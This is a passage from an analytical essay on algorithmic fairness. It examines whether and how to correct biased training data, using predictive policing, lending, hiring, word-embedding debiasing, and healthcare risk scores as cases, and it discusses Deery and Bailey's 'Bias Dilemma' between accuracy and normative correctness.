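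Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The Oakland district with the most recorded incidents had 609, while a district they picked at random had 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. A police force that divided its officers between the two in proportion to drug use would send 61% of them to the first district, but in the model 100% ended up there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Both studies are about a decade old. They simulate what such a program would do under certain assumptions, and neither measured what happened after a police force adopted one.

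Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the dataset. Before training, the program discards a larger share of the crimes found in districts that police visit more often. Suppose police make 900 visits to the north and 100 to the south, and find a crime on every tenth visit. They record 90 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. The program discards 90% of the northern records and 10% of the southern ones, which leaves 9 of each. In the simulations, the corrected urn came close to the estimated rates of drug use.

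Here the correction makes the model more descriptively accurate as well as fairer. But it assumes, generously, that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area, and warn that their remedy might fail in that case.

### What unequal records mean

Ensign and colleagues could check their correction against a separate estimate of drug use. Most developers have only the records, so they have to make an assumption about what produced them. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the trait that a decision should depend on from the measurement used in its place. A college might care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Friedler and colleagues then describe two worldviews about how traits relate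 to measurements.

Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how measurements relate to the trait they are meant to capture. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect the trait closely. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups barely differ in the trait, so any large gap between their measurements comes from the way people measured it. To support the suspicion behind "we're all equal", they cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students.

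Each worldview justifies a different correction. Suppose a developer uses the employer's file as evidence of who could do the job. If what you see is what you get, the 40-point hiring gap reflects a real difference in ability. The developer may then add examples of a group for which the model makes more mistakes, but should leave the gap alone. If we're all equal, the gap is an error, and the developer should reweigh the records so that both groups have a hiring rate of 40%. Either worldview does harm if it is wrong. Friedler and colleagues point out that if the groups do differ, equalizing their outcomes discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

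Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, turn this into a test. In their terms, a model amplifies a disparity if

gap in the model's outputs > gap in the trait itself

Under the worldview "we're all equal", the gap in the trait is zero, so the model must select both groups at the same rate. Under "what you see is what you get", they argue, the model should have equal error rates for both groups. They think neither worldview is likely to hold in practice, and propose intermediate ones with an adjustable number for how biased the data are. For example, if prejudice explained half of the employer's 40-point gap, a model could show a gap of up to 20 points. Even someone who thinks the whole gap is real should object to the cutoff of 0.5, which turned it into a 100-point gap in interviews. The test's weakness is that developers can seldom measure the trait, so they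 have to choose the number by judgement.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the real disagreement about fairness is whether gaps in the data come from people's own choices or from injustice. Some researchers want models to treat similar individuals alike, and others want them to treat groups alike. The two demands look incompatible, but the paper argues that each has versions that fit either explanation of the gaps.

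"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college might accept that applicants from bad schools are less prepared, and still decide not to hold this against them because they didn't choose their schools. Friedler and colleagues say that the mathematics is the same whether groups are equal or a decision-maker treats them as if they were. The moral version matters most for historical bias, because it can justify changing data that everyone agrees are accurate. It also requires deciding the point in people's lives from which to correct for inequality. A college that wants to reward potential at birth will correct for more inequality than a college that looks only at what applicants have achieved since starting secondary school.

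American courts have become less receptive to the moral case for correcting data. Xiang contrasts antisubordination, the doctrine that the law should dismantle the results of past discrimination, with anticlassification, the doctrine that it should stop institutions from treating people differently by race. The Supreme Court followed anticlassification when it struck down affirmative action at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang warns that courts could find many methods for reducing a model's bias illegal for the same reason. Reweighing faces this risk because it weights people differently according to their group.

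### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

A correction can also hurt the people it should help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined a rule that makes a bank lend to equal shares of two groups. A bank would end up with much the same rule if it reweighed its records until the approval rates matched and then followed the corrected model. They assumed that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after defaulting. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

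75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A borrower with a two-thirds chance of repaying neither gains nor loses points on average. One with an 80% chance gains 30 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that cares only about profit therefore lends to people who can expect to gain from the loan. If it must lend to equal shares of both groups, it has to accept more applicants from the lower-scoring group, including some with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

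Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. White applicants made up 82% of the simulated population, so it was cheaper for the bank to equalize rates by lending more to Black applicants than by lending less to white applicants. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did not lower the average score. Requiring equal rates only among people who would repay did not lower it in either case.

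The result is a warning about only one kind of correction. Liu and colleagues consider only credit scores, assume that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score, and follow people through a single loan. They also show that equal lending does harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, and such underestimates are often why people want a correction. They suggest an alternative in which the bank accepts a limited loss of profit and chooses the loans that raise the group's average score the most.

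*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates the effects over a longer period. Equal rates at first harmed the advantaged group, but eventually left both groups better off than when they started. The paper cautions that the best policy depends on the task and the starting conditions. A bank rarely has a formula for how loans change people's lives, so the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) learns the delayed effects from records of what happened after earlier decisions.

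In a recent reply, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) argues that a lender can recover the cost of fairness. Lending to an applicant at the bank's break-even point costs the bank nothing on average. If she repays, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time. The bank can therefore do better in the long run by lending to people slightly below the break-even point. In the paper's experiments on the same credit data, a bank that gave fairness only a little weight always had a fairer policy available that was at least as good for its finances once people's scores had changed.

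This fits the earlier result if we use the numbers in Liu and colleagues' example. Applicants with a repayment chance just under 80% can expect to gain from a loan, and the bank can expect to gain from them later. The harm to borrowers comes from lending to people with less than a two-thirds chance. A partial correction could therefore help both sides where full equality would hurt borrowers.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that if the bank judges its model by how accurately it sorts good borrowers from bad, it can also benefit when people default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify. In that case, an improvement in the model's results is not evidence that the borrowers are better off.

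### Gaps with different causes

The lending example is part of a wider problem. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) traces it to ideal theory, a method in political philosophy that starts by describing a perfectly just society and then favours policies that bring the real one closer to it. Fazelpour and Lipton think most work on fair models does this on a small scale. Researchers choose an equality that would hold in a just world, measure how far a model departs from it, and adjust the model until the gap closes. But the size of a gap doesn't show what caused it or what will happen if someone closes it.

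In American higher education, the gap between Black and white students stems from well-documented discrimination. The gap between East Asian and white students appears to favour East Asian students and arose despite discrimination against them. A rule that requires equal representation treats both gaps as the same fault.

In their other main example, researchers took data on applicants to a graduate program in computer science and applied a method that forbids a model to use gender but requires it to admit men and women at equal rates. The model equalized the rates by favouring applicants to subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. This put women who applied in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning at a disadvantage, although those subfields most needed women. The method constrains the training process, not the data, but a developer who reweighted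 the data and deleted the gender column could get a similar result.

Fazelpour and Lipton also worry that companies use equality on one measure to certify their systems as fair. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on equal selection rates. Equal treatment can still be unjust, as when a judge denies parole to every defendant without reading the files.

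None of this justifies leaving the data as they are. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who criticises people for arguing that institutions should ignore race now because a just society would. This also means copying one feature of an ideal world without asking how the present one came about. Anderson would instead start from a specific injustice, find its causes, and work out who should fix it.

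Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, defend a more modest role for fairness measures. A theory of justice defines what each person should receive, but every real system makes mistakes. They propose using the measures to check whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group. Suppose everyone who would repay a loan should get one. If a bank wrongly refuses 5% of such people in the majority and 20% in a minority, anyone can see the problem without describing a perfect society. Hertweck and colleagues agree with Fazelpour and Lipton that passing such a check doesn't prove a system just.

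The objection is strongest against corrections that a developer chooses only because a gap exists. One example is reweighing the employer's file without asking why the employer hired so few minority applicants. The objection applies much less to discarding surplus crime records, because Ensign and colleagues first identified how patrols distort the file and then reversed that distortion.

### Repairing data and reforming institutions

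Some critics think that even a well-chosen correction addresses the wrong problem. *Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), examines European Union policy documents that recommend correcting datasets as the best way to deal with discrimination by AI. Balayn and Gürses argue that this approach lets technology companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it, and that it draws attention away from whether an institution should use the system at all. They would still allow correction for the narrow range of uses it suits. The report is not an official EDRi position, but Sarah Chander of EDRi writes in the foreword that the network wants bans on some uses of AI.

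Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, also emphasises power. She argues that people at the margins of society are harmed most when these systems fail, while large technology companies and elite universities gain the most from building them. One of her audits of image datasets led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. Developers who think only about correcting a dataset might not consider withdrawing it.

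These critics are right that a corrected dataset doesn't change a police department's priorities or a bank's lending terms. If the Oakland police had used a corrected program, they would still have searched for drugs, but they would have spread the search more evenly.

Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, replies that whether to ban a technology and whether to improve it are separate questions. American police have wrongly arrested several Black men after faulty facial recognition matches. If police are going to keep using the technology, she argues, making it less accurate would lead to more such arrests. She also thinks models are easier to fix than people, because collecting a diverse set of faces, though very hard, is easier than removing the biases of billions of people.

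Her reply holds only if the technology will stay in use whether or not anyone corrects it. Chander doubts this, and warns that a focus on correction may encourage institutions to adopt more systems that discriminate. If a police department would abandon a biased program but keep a corrected one, correcting the program helps keep it in use. Neither side offers evidence on how often institutions make that choice.

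## The case that either choice has a moral cost

Deery and Bailey believe that corrected models hide injustice and that uncorrected models pass it on. In *The Bias Dilemma*, they argue that a developer who must choose whether to correct a language system will often do some moral harm either way. Most of their examples are about gender, but the argument works the same way for any group that people write about with prejudice.

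### The argument step by step

1. A model that captures how people use language also captures the racism and sexism in what they write.
2. The model's output is then normatively incorrect because it is descriptively accurate.
3. Accurate information about prejudice and inequality is often ethically useful. People need it to notice an injustice, prove that it happened and hold someone responsible.
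4. Correcting the model or its output often withholds that information.
5. Leaving the model uncorrected risks spreading the prejudice.
6. So the developer has to accept one of these costs.

The claim that uncorrected models spread prejudice depends on a feedback loop like the ones in hiring and policing. A model's output reaches far more people than the prejudiced text it learned from. Some readers come to believe what they keep seeing and write similar things, and later models learn from their writing. Deery and Bailey support the link between repetition and belief with psychological research in which repetition made even highly implausible statements seem truer, but they don't measure the whole loop.

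Correction withholds information only from people who have no other source for it or don't know to look for one. If a search engine shows more women in results for "CEO", company records still show how many chief executives are women. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, worries about people who never check. He puts women at about 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives, and argues that people who get a rosier impression from pictures will be less aware of the bias and less prepared to fix it. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence that viewers form this impression.

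### A camera that blurs out wrongdoing

Deery and Bailey imagine a camera called the iBlur to show how a correction can do harm. The camera blurs out anything morally objectionable in a scene. If someone robs a shop in front of it, the picture shows the world as it ought to be, without the robbery, so the police can't use it to identify the robber. Similarly, an audio recorder that removed a manager's racist remarks would leave an employee with no recording of them to support a complaint.

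We judge people differently from cameras. A man who makes a racist remark can't excuse himself by saying that it accurately reflects how people around him talk. Deery and Bailey therefore ask whether we want language systems to be more like cameras or more like people. They see some value in systems that work like cameras, and think developers should decide case by case.

Real cameras are not always accurate either. Deery and Bailey discuss research by Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner on Kodak film, whose developers matched skin tones to a picture of a white model. The film showed darker skin badly, although Kodak could have designed film sensitive to a wider range of tones. A system can seem to record the world neutrally while its makers' prejudices distort the result. Deery and Bailey also agree with Ruha Benjamin, who studies race and technology, that we should first ask whose faces a security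 camera records. If the police put most of their cameras in minority neighbourhoods, the collection of pictures may mislead people about who commits crimes, even if every picture is accurate.

### Why only one of four cases is a dilemma

A model can be descriptively accurate or inaccurate, and normatively correct or incorrect. Deery and Bailey name each of the four combinations. The earlier example of the biased bank, whose majority and minority applicants were equally qualified, can illustrate them. Here, a model estimates the bank's approval rates, and the moral view is that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances.

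| Name | Bank's real rates (majority / minority) | Model's estimates | Accurate? | Normatively correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia-land | 45% / 45%, after a reform | 45% / 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Dilemma-land | 60% / 30% | 60% / 30% | Yes | No |
| Fantasy-land | 60% / 30% | 45% / 45% | No | Yes |
| Disaster-land | 60% / 30% | 80% / 10% | No | No |

In Utopia-land, there is nothing to correct. In Disaster-land, moving the estimates from 80% and 10% towards the real rates makes them more accurate and shrinks the gap, so the developer gives nothing up. In Fantasy-land, the model no longer contains the accurate information, so there is none to lose. Some developers may still prefer Fantasy-land, because a false but fair picture may work against a stereotype.

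The developer has to give up something worth having only in Dilemma-land. The estimates of 60% and 30% are normatively incorrect there because they accurately reflect discrimination. Changing them to 45% for everyone hides the discrimination from a regulator, but leaving them alone risks repeating it if the bank uses the model to make decisions. A correction therefore usually moves a model from Dilemma-land to Fantasy-land, and reaching Utopia-land requires the bank to change. Deery and Bailey likewise think no language model will be both accurate and free of prejudice until people stop expressing prejudice in the text it learns from.

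The scheme classifies a model on one question at a time, so the same model can fall into several categories. GPT-3, for example, was roughly accurate about what many web pages said about Muslims but badly wrong about Muslims themselves. Bender and colleagues complain that web text leaves out marginalized people. If they are right, many models are not in Dilemma-land at all. Deery and Bailey reply that the dilemma would remain even if a model learned from everything anyone had ever said or written. The representation bias would be gone, but "she" would still appear near "nurse" more often than "he" does. They acknowledge Arianna Falbo and Travis LaCroix's point that members of minorities often adopt the majority's way of speaking, so even a complete record might not show how they would otherwise talk.

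### Evidence for beliefs that people shouldn't hold

Philosophers had a similar dispute about human beliefs. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all the attendants were Black. Gendler (2011) argues in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that the woman did not ignore the base rate, whatever else she did wrong. If 27 of the 30 Black men in the building were attendants, then a Black man picked at random had a 90% chance of being an attendant.

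But the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't. That should have brought the probability that he was an attendant close to zero, whatever the base rate was. Gendler admits the case is more complicated than it first seems. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Rima Basu describes a version in which male members and male staff all wear tuxedos, so clothing no longer distinguishes them.

Gendler concludes that people who reject racism but live in a society shaped by it must either avoid learning facts about racial groups, which makes their beliefs less accurate, or learn the facts and work to control the associations that follow. She thinks that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

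One of Gendler's examples is close to dataset correction. Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people whether an insurer could charge more in neighbourhoods where claims were more likely. Most people accepted this, but most of them, especially liberals, rejected it after learning that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial composition. Gendler says that they lose knowledge by doing so, but she also suggests that someone who thinks the correlation comes from white privilege could look at the risk figures and then decide not to base prices on them.

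Ignoring group differences in medicine can be dangerous. In the dilemma Puddifoot (2019) describes, people who choose to treat groups alike may make judgments that don't reflect how traits are distributed. Sickle-cell disease, for example, is much more common among people of African descent. A doctor who ignored this could miss a diagnosis, and so could a model if its developer had evened out disease rates across groups in its data.

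Deery and Bailey think machine-learning systems face much the same conflict, and they quote Basu's description of it. But Basu argues that there is no conflict. Her solution is moral encroachment, the idea that a belief needs stronger evidence when it would be worse to get it wrong. If your wife remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays, that is a good enough reason to wait until Saturday to deposit a cheque. But if missing the deposit would lead to overdraft fees, you would need to check, even though her evidence is no weaker than before.

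We might normally believe something once it is 85% likely. Basu would set a higher threshold for believing that a Black man outside a restaurant is a valet, because the assumption demeans him if it is wrong. If the threshold is 99%, a 90% probability is not enough, and withholding judgment is both fair and rational. Similarly, a court won't hold the Blue Bus Company responsible for a crash solely because it runs 80% of the buses in town.

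The evidence in such cases can also be weaker than it looks. Basu imagines that 90% of the restaurant's valets are Black, and takes this to mean that a Black man standing outside is very likely a valet. That doesn't follow. If 9 of the 10 valets are Black and 21 Black male customers are outside with them, then only 9 of the 30 Black men there, or 30%, are valets.

Basu acknowledges that her view could let people form beliefs about dominant groups on thin evidence while requiring more care about everyone else, and that people might manipulate a standard of evidence that moral considerations can change. She also reports an objection by Jennifer Saul to Gendler's view. Saul argues that if opposing racism made people irrational, this would support the right-wing complaint that anti-racists stop others from facing difficult truths. That is a good reason to examine Gendler's argument closely, but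 it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Moral encroachment gives limited support for correcting data. In the club, it leaves the probability at 90% and changes only how much evidence a belief needs. A developer could likewise leave a model's estimate at 90% and require better evidence before the system treats a man as an attendant. This prevents the harm of misjudging a particular man, but it doesn't help with an image generator that keeps showing Black men as valets, which spreads a stereotype without judging any individual.

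Two replies to Gendler also favour keeping the information and controlling its effects. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people take in discriminatory patterns but can avoid the costs Gendler describes by arranging their surroundings so that nothing triggers the associations. Alex Madva, in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, points out that people who had never heard of a stereotype couldn't recognise when someone was being wronged by it. A system that screens messages for racial insults needs the same information.

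### Departing from the statistics on purpose

Accuracy about the past matters less when a model is meant to change an existing pattern. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" to mean any departure from a standard. A model has a statistical bias if it departs from the figures for some population, and a moral bias if it departs from a moral norm. Because the standards differ, removing one bias can create the other. Their example is a model that helps distribute healthcare. Its decisions will affect the future population, so its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want.

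Suppose a hospital gives extra follow-up care to 100 patients a year. Minority patients are 30% of those who need it, but in the past they received only 10 places. A model trained on these records would recommend giving them 10 places again. A developer who thinks care should follow need reweights the records so that the model recommends 30. The corrected model overstates minority patients' past share by 20 places, but it has no bias by the moral standard. If the hospital follows its recommendations, next year's records will show 30 places, and the model will then also describe the hospital's care accurately.

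Danks and London add that if the statistical bias does little harm, we may decide it is not a problem. This limits Deery and Bailey's argument. If only the hospital's staff use the model, and only to allocate places, nobody loses information when the old pattern is missing from its output. The dilemma arises when people also use a model to learn about the world.

A corrected model can mislead people who use it for a new purpose. An auditor who took the corrected hospital model as evidence about last year's care would think minority patients had received 30 places. Danks and London call this *transfer context bias*, meaning that a model performs badly because it is used outside the setting its developers intended. They also describe cases where every option has a drawback. If the law forbids a model to use an informative trait, then using the trait breaks the rule and ignoring it makes the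 predictions less accurate. The developer has to judge which bias is less bad and can't settle that by a technical method.

### What a justified correction leaves owed

In philosophy, a strict moral dilemma arises when a person ought, all things considered, to do each of two things but can't do both. Despite its name, the Bias Dilemma is usually milder than that. Deery and Bailey think developers can weigh the costs and benefits in each case and decide, but they claim that some cost remains even when the decision is right.

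In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, the philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If someone learns that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, they no longer have reason to hold it. But someone who satisfies one of two conflicting desires may still miss what they gave up. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. An obligation that is overridden by a stronger one can leave a *moral remainder*, something the person still has reason to regret or make up for.

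The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an example from Plato in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. The borrower should keep the weapon for now, but repaying debts still matters morally. Basu illustrates Williams's point with Ginny, who has promised Fred to see one film and George to see another on the same night. She can keep only one promise, and if she goes with Fred, she will feel she has to make it up to George.

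The same thing can happen with a dataset. Suppose a developer reweighs the made-up employer's hiring file and is right to do so. Any minority applicants whom the employer rejected out of prejudice still have a claim to acknowledgment, and the corrected model shows no trace of what happened. The developer can partly meet that claim by keeping the original file, publishing the hiring rates of 60% and 20%, and telling users about the correction. A developer who is right to leave a model uncorrected also has obligations to the people its output might stereotype. These might include restricting who can use the model and giving those people a way to complain.

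Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that a stronger reason has defeated. For the hiring file, the explanation is that an investigator needs the hiring rates just as much after the correction, whatever the developer feels. The objection works better for the hospital model, as long as the hospital keeps its records and nobody uses the model to study past care, because it is then hard to say what the developer would still owe.

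### Controlling the output instead

Deery and Bailey think it is often best to leave a model uncorrected and control its output separately for each use. They compare this to orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen. The screen stops the judges' prejudice against women from affecting whom they hire, but it doesn't remove the prejudice. How much a developer can change the output depends on the task.

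A transcript has to record what a speaker said without correction, even if the remark is racist. Deery and Bailey imagine someone watching a speech by Donald Trump on a television with no sound, relying on live captions. If the captions replaced his words with an eloquent talk on feminism, the viewer could not hold him accountable for what he said.

**Translation** leaves very little room for choice, because a translator has to carry a racist sentence into the new language and can choose freely only where the original is ambiguous. The Turkish pronoun "o" doesn't specify gender, so Google could offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" without misrepresenting the original. But the passage about John's brother, the nurse, made his gender clear, so Google Translate's "she" was both wrong and stereotyped. In Deery and Bailey's terms, this error belongs in Disaster-land, since a correct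 translation would have been more accurate and less biased.

That failure dates from 2022 at the latest. It shows that Google's fix for single sentences did not carry over to longer passages, but it is not evidence about today's translators. To test a current system, someone could translate passages in which an earlier sentence settles who "o" refers to, using both stereotypically male and female jobs. Pronouns are a demanding test because the system has to work out whom each one refers to. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave Google Translate an English passage about a couple that mentioned "his car and her car". The French translation used "sa voiture" for both, which lost the contrast.

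Image captioning leaves more room to remove bias without losing accuracy, because many different captions can fit one picture. Deery and Bailey give the example of a photo of a woman kitesurfing. "Woman kitesurfing" describes the picture, while "a disobedient wife" is an insult that nothing in the picture supports. An example about race would be a system that has learned to caption photos of a Black man standing outside a restaurant as "a valet". Changing the caption to "a man outside a restaurant" removes the stereotype and loses no accurate information.

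Dialogue leaves the most room for correcting bias. Deery and Bailey use the line "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", which people often attribute to Aristotle. A transcription system has to write the line down if someone says it, but a chatbot should never give it as its own answer to a question about how wives should behave. If a user asks what Aristotle thought, the chatbot can repeat the line and attribute it to him.

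The dilemma is weaker for any system that answers in full sentences, because it can attribute a disparity to its source. A chatbot can tell a regulator that a bank approves minority applicants at half the rate of similar majority applicants, and add that this looks like discrimination. This gives the regulator accurate information without endorsing what the bank did. A credit score can't include such an explanation, and a picture usually appears without one.

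**Search** is harder to classify. When Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show more women, it made a real inequality less visible. Deery and Bailey doubt that the dilemma applies here, because search results may never have been accurate, and they don't say that Google was wrong. In 2016, a search for "three black teenagers" returned mostly police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned stock photos of smiling young people. Those results weren't a fair sample of Black and white teenagers, and correcting results that are both inaccurate and prejudiced doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

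Image generators show why the control has to fit the request. Varied pictures are a reasonable answer to a request for "a doctor" because it leaves the person's ethnicity open, but a request for "a Nazi soldier in 1943" mostly determines it. Silk describes how Google suspended its Gemini image generator after users who asked for such soldiers got people of several ethnicities in Nazi uniforms.

### The limits of output control

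Deery and Bailey concede that developers who control the output instead of the training data still have to decide whether normative correctness should override accuracy when the accurate output would be useful. A user who sees balanced search results learns no more about the real imbalance than if the company had changed the training data. But the company still has the uncorrected model, so it can show balanced results to the public and accurate ones to a researcher.

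A bigger problem is that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a model. Google researchers released word2vec, a program for making embeddings, and later BERT, an early large language model. Deery and Bailey point out that such a model can end up in many applications its developers never hear about. If the developers leave it uncorrected, everyone who builds on it has to add suitable controls, and someone building a program to sort job applicants may not bother. Correcting it first gives all those applications a corrected starting point, but it gives the same one to people who need an accurate record, such as historians of prejudice.

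Danks and London describe a related problem that can arise even when people use a system for its intended purpose. Developers can rarely specify exactly what a model's output means, and users may misread it. Their example is a surveillance system that scores each person's "surveillance value". The score might measure how likely someone is to be doing something dangerous, or only how uncertain the system is about who they are. If a person's appearance makes them harder for the system to identify, a guard who misreads the score could treat them as a suspect, and a filter for offensive words would not catch the mistake.

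### Corrections that only hide a bias

Correcting the model itself can be shallow too. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two ways of removing gender bias from word embeddings. Goldberg is the same researcher who later defended modelling language as people use it. Both methods define the bias of a word w by how far its list of numbers leans towards "he" or "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

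The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method takes a finished embedding and sets this score to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues' method changes training so that most of the gender information ends up in one number, which users can drop.

A made-up embedding with two numbers for each word shows what can go wrong. The first measures how far the word leans towards "he" (positive) or "she" (negative), and the second stands for everything else about how people use the word. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "captain" is (0.6, −0.8). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.8). None of the words leans towards either gender any more, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

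Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in real embeddings. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most strongly towards each gender and used a program to sort all 1,000 into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict which way 4,000 others had originally leaned. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

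| Test | Bolukbasi method: before | After | Zhao method: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the words' original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses the original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

A program that sorts job applicants could therefore learn to favour words typical of men's résumés even if the embedding had passed the standard test for bias. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hide the bias. Such a correction can have the disadvantages of both choices, because a simple check no longer finds the bias but it can still affect decisions. But an expert who knows where to look can recover most of the information that the correction seems to destroy.

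Gonen and Goldberg studied gender, and they tested older models. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, similarly argues that removing race and ethnicity from an embedding would at best leave a smaller problem. Names, neighbourhoods and occupations would probably still cluster by ethnicity without the direct association, but Gonen and Goldberg did not test this.

They also didn't test dataset correction. One method changes a finished embedding and the other changes how training works, but neither changes the text. *It's All in the Name* got better results by swapping first names as well as gendered words in the text before training. Words then clustered by gender much less cleanly, with a 49% drop on its measure. That weakens the argument that corrections don't work and we should therefore rely on output control. Changing the text may reach associations that a later adjustment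 misses, but if it does, it also removes more of what a historian would want to find.

Output control has one practical advantage. A company that runs its own hiring tool can measure how many minority applicants the tool recommends without knowing where in the model a bias is stored. This works only for uses that the company runs or can inspect. A company that offers its model only through its own service can keep the uncorrected version and add controls for each use. But if anyone can download the model, other people can remove the controls or never add them, so a correction made before release may be the only one that reaches every user.

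## Whether uncorrected data are accurate in the first place

Deery and Bailey's dilemma arises only when the uncorrected model is accurate, and often nobody has checked whether it is. If the records misstate what members of a minority did or could do, the developer can avoid the dilemma by correcting the records, but only if the correction reverses the actual error. Simply closing the gap between groups can leave the error in place or add new ones.

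### Twenty people the records get wrong

A hypothetical training programme has a file on 200 past applicants, 100 from the majority and 100 from a minority. In each group, 50 were qualified. Twenty of the qualified minority applicants, and no one else, had attended a college that the assessors distrusted, so the assessors recorded all 20 as unqualified. The file therefore shows that 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority were qualified, a 20-point gap that is entirely due to label bias.

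A model that learns this pattern and reproduces the file perfectly is wrong about 20 of the 200 people, so its true accuracy is 90%. But developers usually test a model on records from the same source, where this one would score 100%. A model that accepted all 100 qualified people would disagree with the file about 20 of them and score 90%, so a developer who compared the two scores would choose the less accurate model.

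Fairness tests based on the file also give wrong results. According to the file, the first model finds every qualified applicant in both groups, but it actually finds all the qualified majority applicants and only 60% of the qualified minority applicants. The better model appears lax towards the minority because it accepts 20 of the 70 minority applicants listed as unqualified, or 29%, and none of the majority applicants listed as unqualified.

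*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect. It compares models' results on "silver" labels, which were systematically biased, with their results on more reliable "gold" labels. It reports that training on the silver labels amplified the bias.

Equalising the two groups' rates doesn't make the labels accurate. The records list 80 of the 200 applicants as qualified, or 40%. To bring each group to 40%, Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method would change ten minority rejections to acceptances and ten majority acceptances to rejections. If those ten minority applicants all came from the distrusted college, the new file has 20 false labels, as many as the original: ten other applicants from that college are still wrongly listed as unqualified, and ten qualified majority applicants now are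 too. If none of the ten came from that college, the new file has 40 false labels.

| Model | Accepts (majority / minority) | Accuracy by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the file | 50 / 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Equal rates of 40%, best case | 40 / 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Equal rates of 40%, worst case | 40 / 40 | 90% | 80% |
| Accepts everyone qualified | 50 / 50 | 90% | 100% |

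The last model also has equal rates, but only because the two groups really were equally qualified. The developer produces this model by finding out what the assessors did and correcting the 20 false entries.

### Healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known real case of this kind is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program at a hospital that automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%.

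The program predicted each patient's costs for the coming year without using race, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Anyone who checked the predictions against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the cutoff for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. This happened because hospitals and doctors spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions.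 Scores that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to that of white patients.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. No retrained model produced this increase, although people often quote it as the effect of fixing the program.

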